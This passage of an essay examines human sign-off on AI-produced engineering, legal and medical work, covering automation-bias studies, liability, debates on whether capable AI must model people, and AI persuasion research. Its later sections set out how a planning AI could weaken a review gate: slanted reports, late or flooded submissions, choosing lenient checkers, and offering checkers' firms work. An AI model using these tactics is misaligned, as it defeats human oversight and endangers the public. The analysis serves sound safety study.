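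Software can speed up this kind of signing. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes a system at the health insurer Cigna that flagged claims when the test or treatment wasn't on an approved list for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures and reviewed claims only after patients had received treatment. That is a reasonable defence of the software, but it doesn't explain what the doctors' signatures added.

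Ben Green (2022) thinks the law often makes this mistake. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and argued that most rely on people for oversight they do badly. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it reassures the public and allows agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

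Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) is more concerned about the overseers. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, she compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology and its makers by taking the blame. One case that fits is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had reportedly been watching a video on a phone, so she wasn't blameless, but people are also bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs help.

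Courts can avoid some of this unfairness. In Kansas, the judge fined the lawyers according to their share of the fault and spared the junior, who had the least power to object.

### Experiments on deference to AI

Robo-signers hardly looked at what they signed. Several experiments have tested people who do look, by giving them AI advice that is sometimes wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

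Training in using AI doesn't solve the problem either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six diagnostic cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73%, while the doctors who saw advice without errors scored 85%.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) found a similar pattern among more than 1,300 people solving reasoning puzzles. Compared with people working alone, those who could consult an AI assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher when the AI was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they were doing made them overrule the AI's wrong answers more often, though many people still accepted them.

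None of the participants in these studies risked a lawsuit, so real signatories might be more careful. But the planted errors were also far more frequent than a good system's errors would be, and people are worse at finding things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A signatory who has approved hundreds of sound AI designs in a row is in a similar position.

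Overruling an AI doesn't always improve the result. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of them was better alone. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to lower performance. A signatory can therefore do harm by refusing the wrong things, though one who accepts everything is useless.

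### What a working gate needs

A simple calculation shows why a signature can fail in so many ways. Let $r$ be the chance that the signatory really examines a piece of faulty work, $d$ the chance that the examination reveals the fault, and $f$ the chance that the signatory then refuses to sign. The share of faulty work that the gate stops is

$$s = r \times d \times f .$$

If all three are 0.9, the gate stops 73% of faulty work. If volume pushes $r$ down to 0.1, it stops only 8%, even if the signatory is just as expert and brave.

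Time mainly affects $r$. It is also the easiest condition to check from outside, because anyone can divide a reviewer's hours by the number of decisions. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per decision, so we can rule out a real examination without knowing what they were thinking.

Detection depends on expertise, which people can lose by relying on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of colonoscopies before its introduction and 22% afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall, because the study was not randomized.

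It also depends on independent information. A signatory who reads only the AI's summary can't notice what the summary leaves out. The footbridge's checking engineers avoid this by building their own models. Asking people to form a view before they see the AI's has a similar purpose, but it has a drawback. When Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, the radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

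The signer's freedom to refuse determines $f$. The junior lawyer in Kansas wasn't in a position to reject his senior colleague's brief, and the designer of the Miami bridge had hired the firm that reviewed its work. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica in 2024 that the company had threatened to fire her for working too slowly, which Cigna disputed. A licence can help because it lets an engineer tell an impatient employer that sealing the drawings would be illegal.

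Personal cost for error gives people a reason to use their time and freedom. Suppose that checking costs the signatory $c$, that a fraction $p$ of the work is faulty, and that signing faulty work leads to an expected penalty of $L$. A purely self-interested signatory checks only if

$$p \times d \times L > c .$$

Suppose a lawyer's check costs $300 and finds 90% of errors. With a $3,000 penalty, checking is worthwhile only if more than 11% of briefs contain errors. If AI improves until only 1% do, the penalty has to exceed $33,000. The Sixth Circuit's sanctions of over $100,000 for two lawyers were large enough, but only if courts nearly always catch the errors. The calculation leaves out reputation and conscience, which make many people check anyway, but it still shows why better AI can weaken a gate. Every improvement lowers $p$ and therefore the signatory's incentive to check, even if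 one of the remaining faults could bring down a bridge.

Regulators could directly measure how well signatories catch faults by planting some in the work and counting how many they find. Airports already do this by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. Planting a few unsafe renewals would tell regulators much more about Doctronic's reviewers than the reviewers' 91% rate of agreement does.

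### Whether liability deters anyway

Defenders of signatures can accept that many signatories barely look at what they sign, and still argue that liability mainly affects what signatories do earlier, when they decide whom to hire, which tools to allow and what to demand of subordinates. An executive who reads none of the accounting entries may still have built the system that catches false ones. The local law firm in the Kansas case has now banned the use of generative AI without permission from both the client and the supervising lawyer. It is also preparing a policy that requires its lawyers to check every citation in briefs they file for other firms.

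The best evidence for this view comes from auditing. In 2009 the United Kingdom began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report personally, not just in the firm's name. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) found that audit quality then improved by several measures, and that audits became more expensive, as one would expect if partners were doing more work. But when the United States began publishing partners' names in 2017 without requiring a personal signature, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found no clear improvement. Naming partners may have added little because American partners already faced a serious risk of lawsuits.

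The record of fake citations is less encouraging. As of 18 February 2026, a database that Elrod cited listed 239 American cases involving lawyers. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 220 AI-related cases in federal courts in the first three months of 2026 alone. Lawyers were also using AI far more, so the share of briefs with fake citations could have fallen while the number of cases rose. We can't tell, because nobody has published the total number of AI-assisted briefs.

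Liability also affects the AI only through people. A fined lawyer may choose a better tool or check its output, but the fine doesn't change what the tool was built to achieve. If an outcome-steering planner needs one engineer's seal to get a footbridge built, it can take the engineer's fear of losing a licence into account. It might respond by making the bridge safer or by making the drawings look safer, and the engineer still needs time, expertise and independent information to tell the difference.

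## Whether technical excellence requires a model of people

A planner can exploit an engineer's fear of losing a licence only if it can predict what the engineer will do. According to premise 2, a system can't excel at making technical work succeed without such predictions. AI safety researchers have argued about whether this is true since at least 2019, because some of them hoped to build systems that excelled at science or engineering while knowing very little about people.

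### A transit system and its judges

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the case for such systems in 2019. They imagined a city that wants an AI system to design its public transport. Engineers first try the system on data from invented cities, some of them outlandish. Each time, it produces a sensible-looking network, with supporting arguments and figures. The engineers then have to decide whether to trust the system with the real city.

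Kumar and Garrabrant think this depends partly on whether the system models people. The engineers can't directly observe whether a network is good, only whether it looks good to them. If the system models transport but not its judges, it has few ways to get their approval other than designing a good network. If it can predict their reactions, it could also find a bad network that they would like, which may be easier. Similarly, a high exam mark is weaker evidence about a student who prepared only with past papers.

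We can put rough numbers on this. Let $g$ be the share of the system's designs that are good, $a$ the chance that the engineers approve a good design, and $b$ the chance that they approve a bad one. Then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{g\,a}{g\,a + (1-g)\,b} .$$

Suppose half of the designs are good, and the engineers approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good about 90% of the time. If the system learns to make bad designs so attractive that the engineers approve 60% of them, the figure drops to 61%, even though the engineers are as careful as before. (Engineers who keep rejecting designs and adjusting the system can also end up selecting for designs that fool them, but Kumar and Garrabrant consider that a weaker pressure.)

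A model of people could also raise $g$, the share of good designs, because a transit network has to suit its passengers. If $g$ rose to 80%, an approved design would be good 86% of the time, even if the engineers approved 60% of the bad ones. That is nearly as high as before, but the engineers' approval would add only six percentage points instead of forty, so the city would be relying mostly on the system and very little on their review.

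Predicting how people will behave when they use a design is also different from predicting how others will judge it. Arup's engineers needed to know how walkers push on a swaying bridge deck. That knowledge is a model of people in a modest sense, but it would have been little help in persuading a regulator.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug can make a system use its knowledge of what people want against them. OpenAI once accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training GPT-2. The same bug reversed a penalty that kept the text natural, so the model still wrote fluently. But it learned to produce only sexually explicit text, because its human raters had instructions to give such text very low scores. Nobody noticed until training had finished. A similar mistake in a system that knew only about puzzles would probably produce bad puzzle solutions.

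They admit that human models are hard to avoid. Someone has to turn a vague wish, such as a good transport network, into a precise task, and written objectives usually leave out things that people care about. That is why many researchers want systems that can infer what their users mean. Even an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever set it. For some tasks, learning from people may be the best way to perform well.

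Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, replied that avoiding human models would greatly reduce performance. He thinks of instructions as bits of information, each of which halves the number of behaviours a system might choose, so twenty bits are enough to pick one behaviour out of about a million. A very useful system needs many bits about what people want, and a system that has them and interprets them correctly already understands people well.

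This argument is strong for general assistants but weaker for engineering. A bridge design code contains a lot of information about what people want, such as how much load a deck must carry and how high its railings must be. Writing the code required an understanding of pedestrians, but a program can follow it without a model of why anyone wants a railing.

### An AI that knows only science

In 2020 Evan Hubinger described a proposal he called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in those fields and use transparency tools, which examine what happens inside a neural network, to make sure the system wasn't modeling anything else. Such a system would be much worse at tricking people because it would contain so little information about them. It might still cure major diseases or develop nanotechnology.

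STEM AI is an attempt to avoid premise 2, while accepting premise 1, by dividing the labour. The system would solve technical problems, like the scientist in Latour's story who stays at her bench, while people raised money and dealt with regulators.

Hubinger saw several weaknesses in the idea. A sufficiently powerful problem-solver might end up competing with people for resources, and knowing little about people would make that conflict harder for it to win but not impossible. A system limited to its own field could still design another system without that limit. It was unclear whether training on technical problems alone could keep up with other methods. STEM AI also couldn't help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, because that requires reasoning about people. It could therefore make dangerous technology easier to build without making AI safer.

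### What the system does and how people train it

In a 2021 discussion of human models, Garrabrant and Shah agreed that modelling people is in some sense close to manipulating them. Garrabrant explained that he mainly meant overseers would find the two hard to tell apart. He thought that after many years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to manipulate them.

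This helps with an objection a reader raised to the 2019 argument. Suppose a data scientist in a police department wants to predict which crimes detectives will solve. It would be silly to forbid this because the model is too close to one that plans the perfect crime. On Garrabrant's account it isn't very close, because anyone can inspect a simple statistical model and see what it does. The objection is weaker when the model is a large neural network, which is much harder to inspect.

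Shah's main claim was that how much a system models people depends primarily on what its developers want it to do, not on where its training feedback comes from. He suggested placing human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10. A system that does physics could stay low even if people trained it, while one that does sales or marketing would have to be high.

Garrabrant replied that some kinds of feedback reveal much more about people than others. If trainers mark only a system's answers to physics problems, the marks may reveal very little about the trainers. If they also judge how it reasoned, it has to learn what they regard as good reasoning. Shah agreed and guessed, with made-up numbers, that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, but in a marketing system by only about 1%. Both men could be right, because even after a tenfold increase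 the physics system might contain little information about people, so the task may matter most. But close supervision, which is supposed to make systems safer, would also teach a physics system about its supervisors.

Shah had no doubt that some scientific work needs no model of people. His example was AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. He was more doubtful that anyone would build a general scientific reasoner this way, because learning from people how to reason is much easier than working it out from scratch. He also thought that a system's ignorance of people would protect us less as systems became more capable. A system far more intelligent than people, with goals of its own, might seek more resources, and it could then quickly learn about the people around it.

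### Proving theorems and doing science

Later in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated how far an AI could go in mathematics and science without becoming dangerous. Ngo suggested that a system could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals in the real world. Yudkowsky accepted that a system might prove one famous conjecture by combining a vast number of shallow patterns with a very wide search, but he thought science was a much harder case.

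Part of the difference is that people have to understand and judge a scientific result, while a program can check a proof. Yudkowsky put more weight on the fact that a system doing science has to model the real world to come up with hypotheses about it. Many kinds of science also involve planning experiments, which means searching for actions whose results will distinguish between hypotheses.

Only the need for human judges directly supports premise 2. Planning an experiment requires a system to choose actions by their predicted results, but those results may have nothing to do with anyone's opinion. To find out why the Millennium Bridge swayed, for example, an experimenter could look for a crowd size at which the rival explanations predict different movements. That requires a model of how people walk, while an experiment on proteins requires no model of people at all.

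Ngo saw modelling the real world as a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that hardly differ from mathematics to people running around in physical bodies. Yudkowsky agreed that a system that only analysed data it had not helped collect might be less dangerous than one that did active science, though more dangerous than one that did only mathematics.

Their deeper disagreement was about which abilities come together. Yudkowsky compared a system trained on one task to a car-driving AI that has only driven red cars but could probably drive a blue one. People prove theorems with brains that evolved for making tools and dealing with other people, so he expected an AI's mathematical ability to extend to other things. Ngo thought these abilities occur together in people partly because of an accident of evolution. He pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, could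 do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals.

Yudkowsky could be right about this even if premise 2 is false, because a system may acquire a model of people from the way people build it, though its task never requires one.

### Proofs that a program checks

That is roughly what happened in mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of AI agents running Anthropic's Claude spent 11 days writing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. It includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who set up the project, gave the agents only occasional instructions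 about what to prove next.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Lean checked the proof's logic and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no placeholders for missing steps. Another program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement that Mathlib gives for the theorem. After Andrew Wiles presented his original proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to repair the gap, with help from a former student.

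Human judgement had played an even larger part in the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Remmert and Waldecker use its history in *Big mathematics* to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. In 2024 a contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* suggested making a computer-checked version of the proof a standard challenge for AI, since its length made it hopeless to ask people to produce one. The company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in October 2026. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

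Premise 2 is about success, and passing Lean's check establishes only correctness, so these proofs don't refute it. They would refute a broader premise that covered every kind of technical excellence, because they are as demanding as almost any technical work and the systems could finish them without predicting what any mathematician would accept. Kevin Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to lead a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, praised the achievement but said that it tells us nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic doesn't think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can understand. Writing a good explanation takes a model of people, because the writer has to predict which steps readers will find obvious.

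The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem also knew about people. They ran on a general-purpose model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and such models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Their proof also followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument that three mathematicians had written for human readers. This fits Shah's expectation that learning from people would be easier than starting from scratch. It is a problem for STEM AI, because a company that wants the best theorem prover has little reason to exclude human writing from the training data.

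We can't tell how much the model of people helped, because nobody has built an equally capable system without one for comparison. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can succeed without one, but AlphaFold doesn't write long arguments. The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after switching to a platform with a shared map of how the theorems depended on each other, which they used to decide what to prove next. So even coordination, which takes up much of human engineers' time, may depend more on good records than on understanding one's colleagues.

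Premise 3 depends on whether the system has a model of people at all. A general-purpose system that ignores people while proving a theorem can still use what it knows about them when it next has to write to a regulator.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers want

Programming is a harder case because a person usually makes the final decision. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. The systems may not have understood maintainers well enough, but weak testing was also part of the problem. *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks* notes that SWE-bench, the benchmark METR used, runs only the test files that the original change modified. It cites a 2026 study in which researchers ran the developers' complete set of tests and found that 7.2% to 8.4% of the changes the benchmark had accepted were broken. A programmer could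 avoid those failures without knowing anything about the maintainer.

FrontierCode tries to measure the rest of what maintainers want. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the original tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and less serious points such as readability. If $x_i$ is 1 when a change meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, then

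$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change fails any blocker,} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A system that clears every blocker on 60% of tasks, earns three quarters of the available credit on each of those, and scores zero on the rest would average 45%. A system's average score is therefore never higher than the share of tasks on which it clears every blocker, and is usually lower.

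Cognition explains that the grader uses hidden tests and also runs the AI's own tests on the original, faulty code. The AI's tests should fail there, because a test that passes hasn't detected the fault. Other checks limit which files a change may touch and how large it can be. A language model then judges qualities such as readability against the maintainers' written criteria. To find flaws in the criteria, each task's creator tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then tries to write a valid solution that fails them.

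The AI systems receive a short description of the task and the project's general guidelines, and have to infer what else the maintainers want. One task asked for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. Users would see the same message, but the solution failed a blocker because if someone later changed where the function sent its output, only the first line would go to the new place.

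The maintainer has a technical reason for this preference, though it looks like a matter of taste. A system could work out the preference by thinking about how the program might change, without knowing who would review the code. Many good reviewers' preferences are probably like this, so getting better at software engineering will also make a system better at satisfying reviewers.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October. It covers more projects and has stricter criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Every model in Cognition's comparison scored lower on it.

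| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its own comparison.

Cognition says that models still struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints, and anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes. Inferring wishes and unstated constraints requires some kind of model of people, but anticipating consequences mostly requires understanding software. The overall scores don't show how much each weakness contributes. The new tasks are also larger, so the lower scores don't show that models are especially bad at understanding maintainers.

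A programmer who doesn't know what a maintainer wants can often just ask, so a detailed model of people is less necessary. But the programmer still has to realise there is something to ask about.

### How much modelling different tasks need

Some technical tasks don't require a model of people, such as sizing the members of a footbridge for given loads, predicting the shape of a protein, or proving a theorem that someone has already stated in Lean. People may have thought hard about the loads or the theorem statement, but an AI system can take them as given.

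Other tasks require a system to know a reviewer's published standards. A system could prepare a complete submission to a bridge regulator by treating the regulator's rules as part of the specification. It would be predicting the regulator's behaviour, but only by assuming that officials will follow their own rules. This should be enough for much routine engineering, and for any code change whose maintainers have written down everything they care about.

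Reviewers' tastes matter when published standards don't settle a question, as often happens in code review, academic peer review and architectural design. A system can learn these tastes from past decisions without knowing much about anyone's personality. But this kind of knowledge worried Kumar and Garrabrant because it can help a system make bad work look good. The danger is greatest where reviewers have few independent ways to check the work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that at least some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other sciences.

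A particular person's psychology matters most when that person has a lot of discretion. London's Garden Bridge needed the mayor to guarantee its maintenance costs, and no rule determined whether he would. *AIs and Humans with Agency* (Mumford, 2026) argues that AI systems doing office work will need a "theory of mind", an understanding that their colleagues have their own thoughts, plans and emotions. One of its examples is an AI that Anthropic put in charge of an office vending machine. When an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, the AI ordered a supply of them, which didn't sell.

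That mistake supports a weaker claim than Mumford's. The AI needed to know what office workers usually buy and what they find funny, but it didn't need a detailed understanding of the employee who made the joke. It could also have asked a few other people whether they wanted one. Asking works less well in a negotiation, where people have reasons to hide what they would accept, or when they haven't made up their minds. A mayor who is undecided about a bridge can't say what the decision will be, so a system that has to plan around the decision must predict it.

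## Informing, persuading and manipulating

A system that can predict what an undecided mayor will do can also look for ways to change the mayor's mind. According to premise 3, a planner will do so whenever that helps it reach its goal. Influence isn't alarming in itself, because good engineers influence people all the time. Suppose an engineer shows the city that a crowd could make the new footbridge sway, and recommends dampers. The city pays for them on that advice and is better off. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give a similar example of an AI system that chooses maths exercises for students. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't. Premise 3 becomes worrying only if the influence that helps the planner is of a bad kind, so we need a way to tell which kinds are bad.

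### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most of their accounts into three groups.

One view is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. Taken literally, this standard would exclude guilt trips, because people can still reason while being made to feel guilty. A looser version counts any hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They think it can cost people money but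 that the deeper harm is to their autonomy. Noggle objects that nagging and peer pressure are obvious, yet most people would call them manipulative.

Some philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. A manipulator can give someone a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or get them to pay too much attention to something that hardly matters. They disagree about whether the belief or emotion has to be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. If the manipulator is an AI system, that opinion is hard to establish. Nagging and emotional blackmail are also a problem for this account, because they needn't trick anyone.

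Treating manipulation as pressure accounts for those cases. The manipulator attaches a penalty to refusing, but not one so severe that the other person has no real choice. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he would be upset if a patient refused a drug, so the patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. Most defenders of this account claim only that some manipulation works this way, so they can accept that trickery is manipulation too. Noggle's own theory is that both work by causing mistakes. Trickery causes faulty beliefs or feelings, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work, and thinks that influence can be more or less manipulative.

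Carroll and colleagues describe four things that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might include, though they don't settle on a definition. Two of these are incentive and intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its score in training, though it may never learn to act on that incentive. It has intent if something like planning leads it to choose a behaviour for its effects, whether or not it has a mind. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition that left it out could count a single random output as manipulation.

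Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence is persuasion when people know about it and meaningfully agree to it, and coercion when they know about it but don't agree. Harm is the hardest to determine, because it requires a guess about how someone would have changed without the system and a judgement about which changes are bad. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains. Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, count an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning as a harm even if it fails.

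### Five ways to get a footbridge approved

Suppose a planner wants the checking engineer to sign the certificate for the footbridge. The table compares five things it could do.

| What the planner does | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses a true but minor advantage | If the checker doesn't notice the slant | If it distracts from something important | No |
| Flatters the checker | If the purpose is hidden | If the praise is insincere | Slight |
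| Submits late on a Friday | If the timing looks accidental | Doubtful | Only with a tight deadline |
| Chooses the most lenient checker | Not on the checker | Not of the checker | No |
| Offers the checker's firm future work | No | No | Possibly |

Every sentence in a slanted report can be true. The report might spend two pages on the deck's low-maintenance paint and one line on a weld that could crack under repeated loading. Carroll and colleagues compare this to keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, similarly warns that chatbots can mislead by omission even when their claims are accurate. Checking each sentence would therefore miss the problem, so the checker needs to know whether the report's emphasis matches the risks.

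Flattery is harder to classify, because praise can be deserved. Noggle also points out that people dress up for interviews to make an impression that has little to do with how they are from day to day, and it would be odd to call that manipulation.

A late Friday submission doesn't have to create any false belief. If it succeeds, that is because the checker is tired and wants to go home. The planner's defender could reply that every submission has to arrive at some time. Noggle answers a similar defence by pointing out that passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

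A planner who chooses a lenient checker doesn't influence the checker, who may still read everything carefully and give an honest opinion. If the planner misleads anyone, it misleads the regulator and the public, who assume that a lenient checker's certificate means as much as any other. The regulator's say in choosing the check team partly guards against this.

The planner offers future work openly, and everyone understands the offer. A checker who accepts it knows about the influence and agrees to it, so by Carroll and colleagues' test the planner has merely persuaded the checker. But the offer is still corrupt, because the checker has a duty to the people who will walk across the bridge, and they haven't agreed to the influence.

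A reasonable working definition of manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or misleading a person's judgement. This covers the slanted report, insincere flattery and probably the Friday submission, but not the lenient checker or the offer of work, either of which could make the check worthless. A system trained never to manipulate anyone could therefore still get bad designs approved.

### Acting on a gate without persuading anyone

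A planner can influence the decision at a gate without arguing for its own design, by choosing who decides, when they decide, what information they have, and what they stand to gain or lose.

A design can affect who decides whether to approve it. The footbridge's single 60-metre span puts it in the category that requires checkers from a separate organisation. A pier in the middle of the road would turn it into two 30-metre spans, which could put it in a less strict category. The planner could have ordinary reasons to add a pier, such as cost, or to leave it out, such as the risk of lorries hitting it. Someone looking at the drawings couldn't tell whether the planner had added the pier to save steel or to avoid the outside checkers.

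A planner could use timing to avoid scrutiny, for example by submitting just before a funding deadline or sending so many documents at once that nobody can read them all. The registration for a medical trial, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives among the conditions that can lead doctors to accept AI advice uncritically.

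Information can affect a decision through its wording as well as its content. Noggle cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon describes it as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. A planner could also make its work harder to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an algorithm when its output is hard to verify independently. A complicated calculation with no intermediate results might therefore get less scrutiny than a simple one.

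Incentives include penalties as well as rewards. A planner that can't offer the checker's firm more work might still arrange a fixed fee, so that every extra hour of checking costs the firm money.

These tactics weaken different parts of a gate. A gate stops 73% of faulty work if the chances of a real examination ($r$), of detecting the fault ($d$) and of refusing to sign ($f$) are all 0.9. Suppose a rushed deadline cuts $r$ to 0.6, a confusing report does the same to $d$, and the hope of future contracts does the same to $f$. The gate then stops only

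$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 22\%$$

of faulty work, though nobody has tried to convince the checker that the design is safe. Choosing a different checker could change all three numbers at once.

The same choices can also make a gate stronger. A planner could pick an expert checker, submit early, point out the weakest part of the design and pay for the extra hours. The checker might find a fault that the planner missed, which gives the planner a reason to do this if its score depends on the bridge staying up for decades, but not if it depends only on the signature.

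### How persuasive current systems are

AI systems are also good at open argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the models moved participants about 9 points towards the position they were assigned to argue for, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive conditions would move people by about 16 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

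The most persuasive models were mostly those that made the most factual claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the conversation to the individual never increased persuasion by more than one point.

Models tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when the researchers told it to use information and 78% when they gave it other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors were more likely a by-product of making so many claims.

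One part of the study closely resembles the planner in premise 3. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive, much as the footbridge system might choose between two covering letters. With open-source models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had asked for less accuracy, but accuracy played no part in how the system chose replies. These changes are small, and the method made commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive.

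Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

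Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. An engineer checking a design has more time and better tools, but could also struggle with a huge volume of claims. Limiting how much an AI system may send with a design might therefore protect a gate with little downside, provided the limit still allows it to include the calculations.

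A checker's signature is an action, though, and what changes people's opinions may not change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI asked them to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, it raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight approaches, focusing on facts about the issue raised the share least, by 16.2 points, while a mixture of techniques raised it by 23.7. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so AI may be better at getting a sympathetic reviewer to act than at winning over a hostile one.

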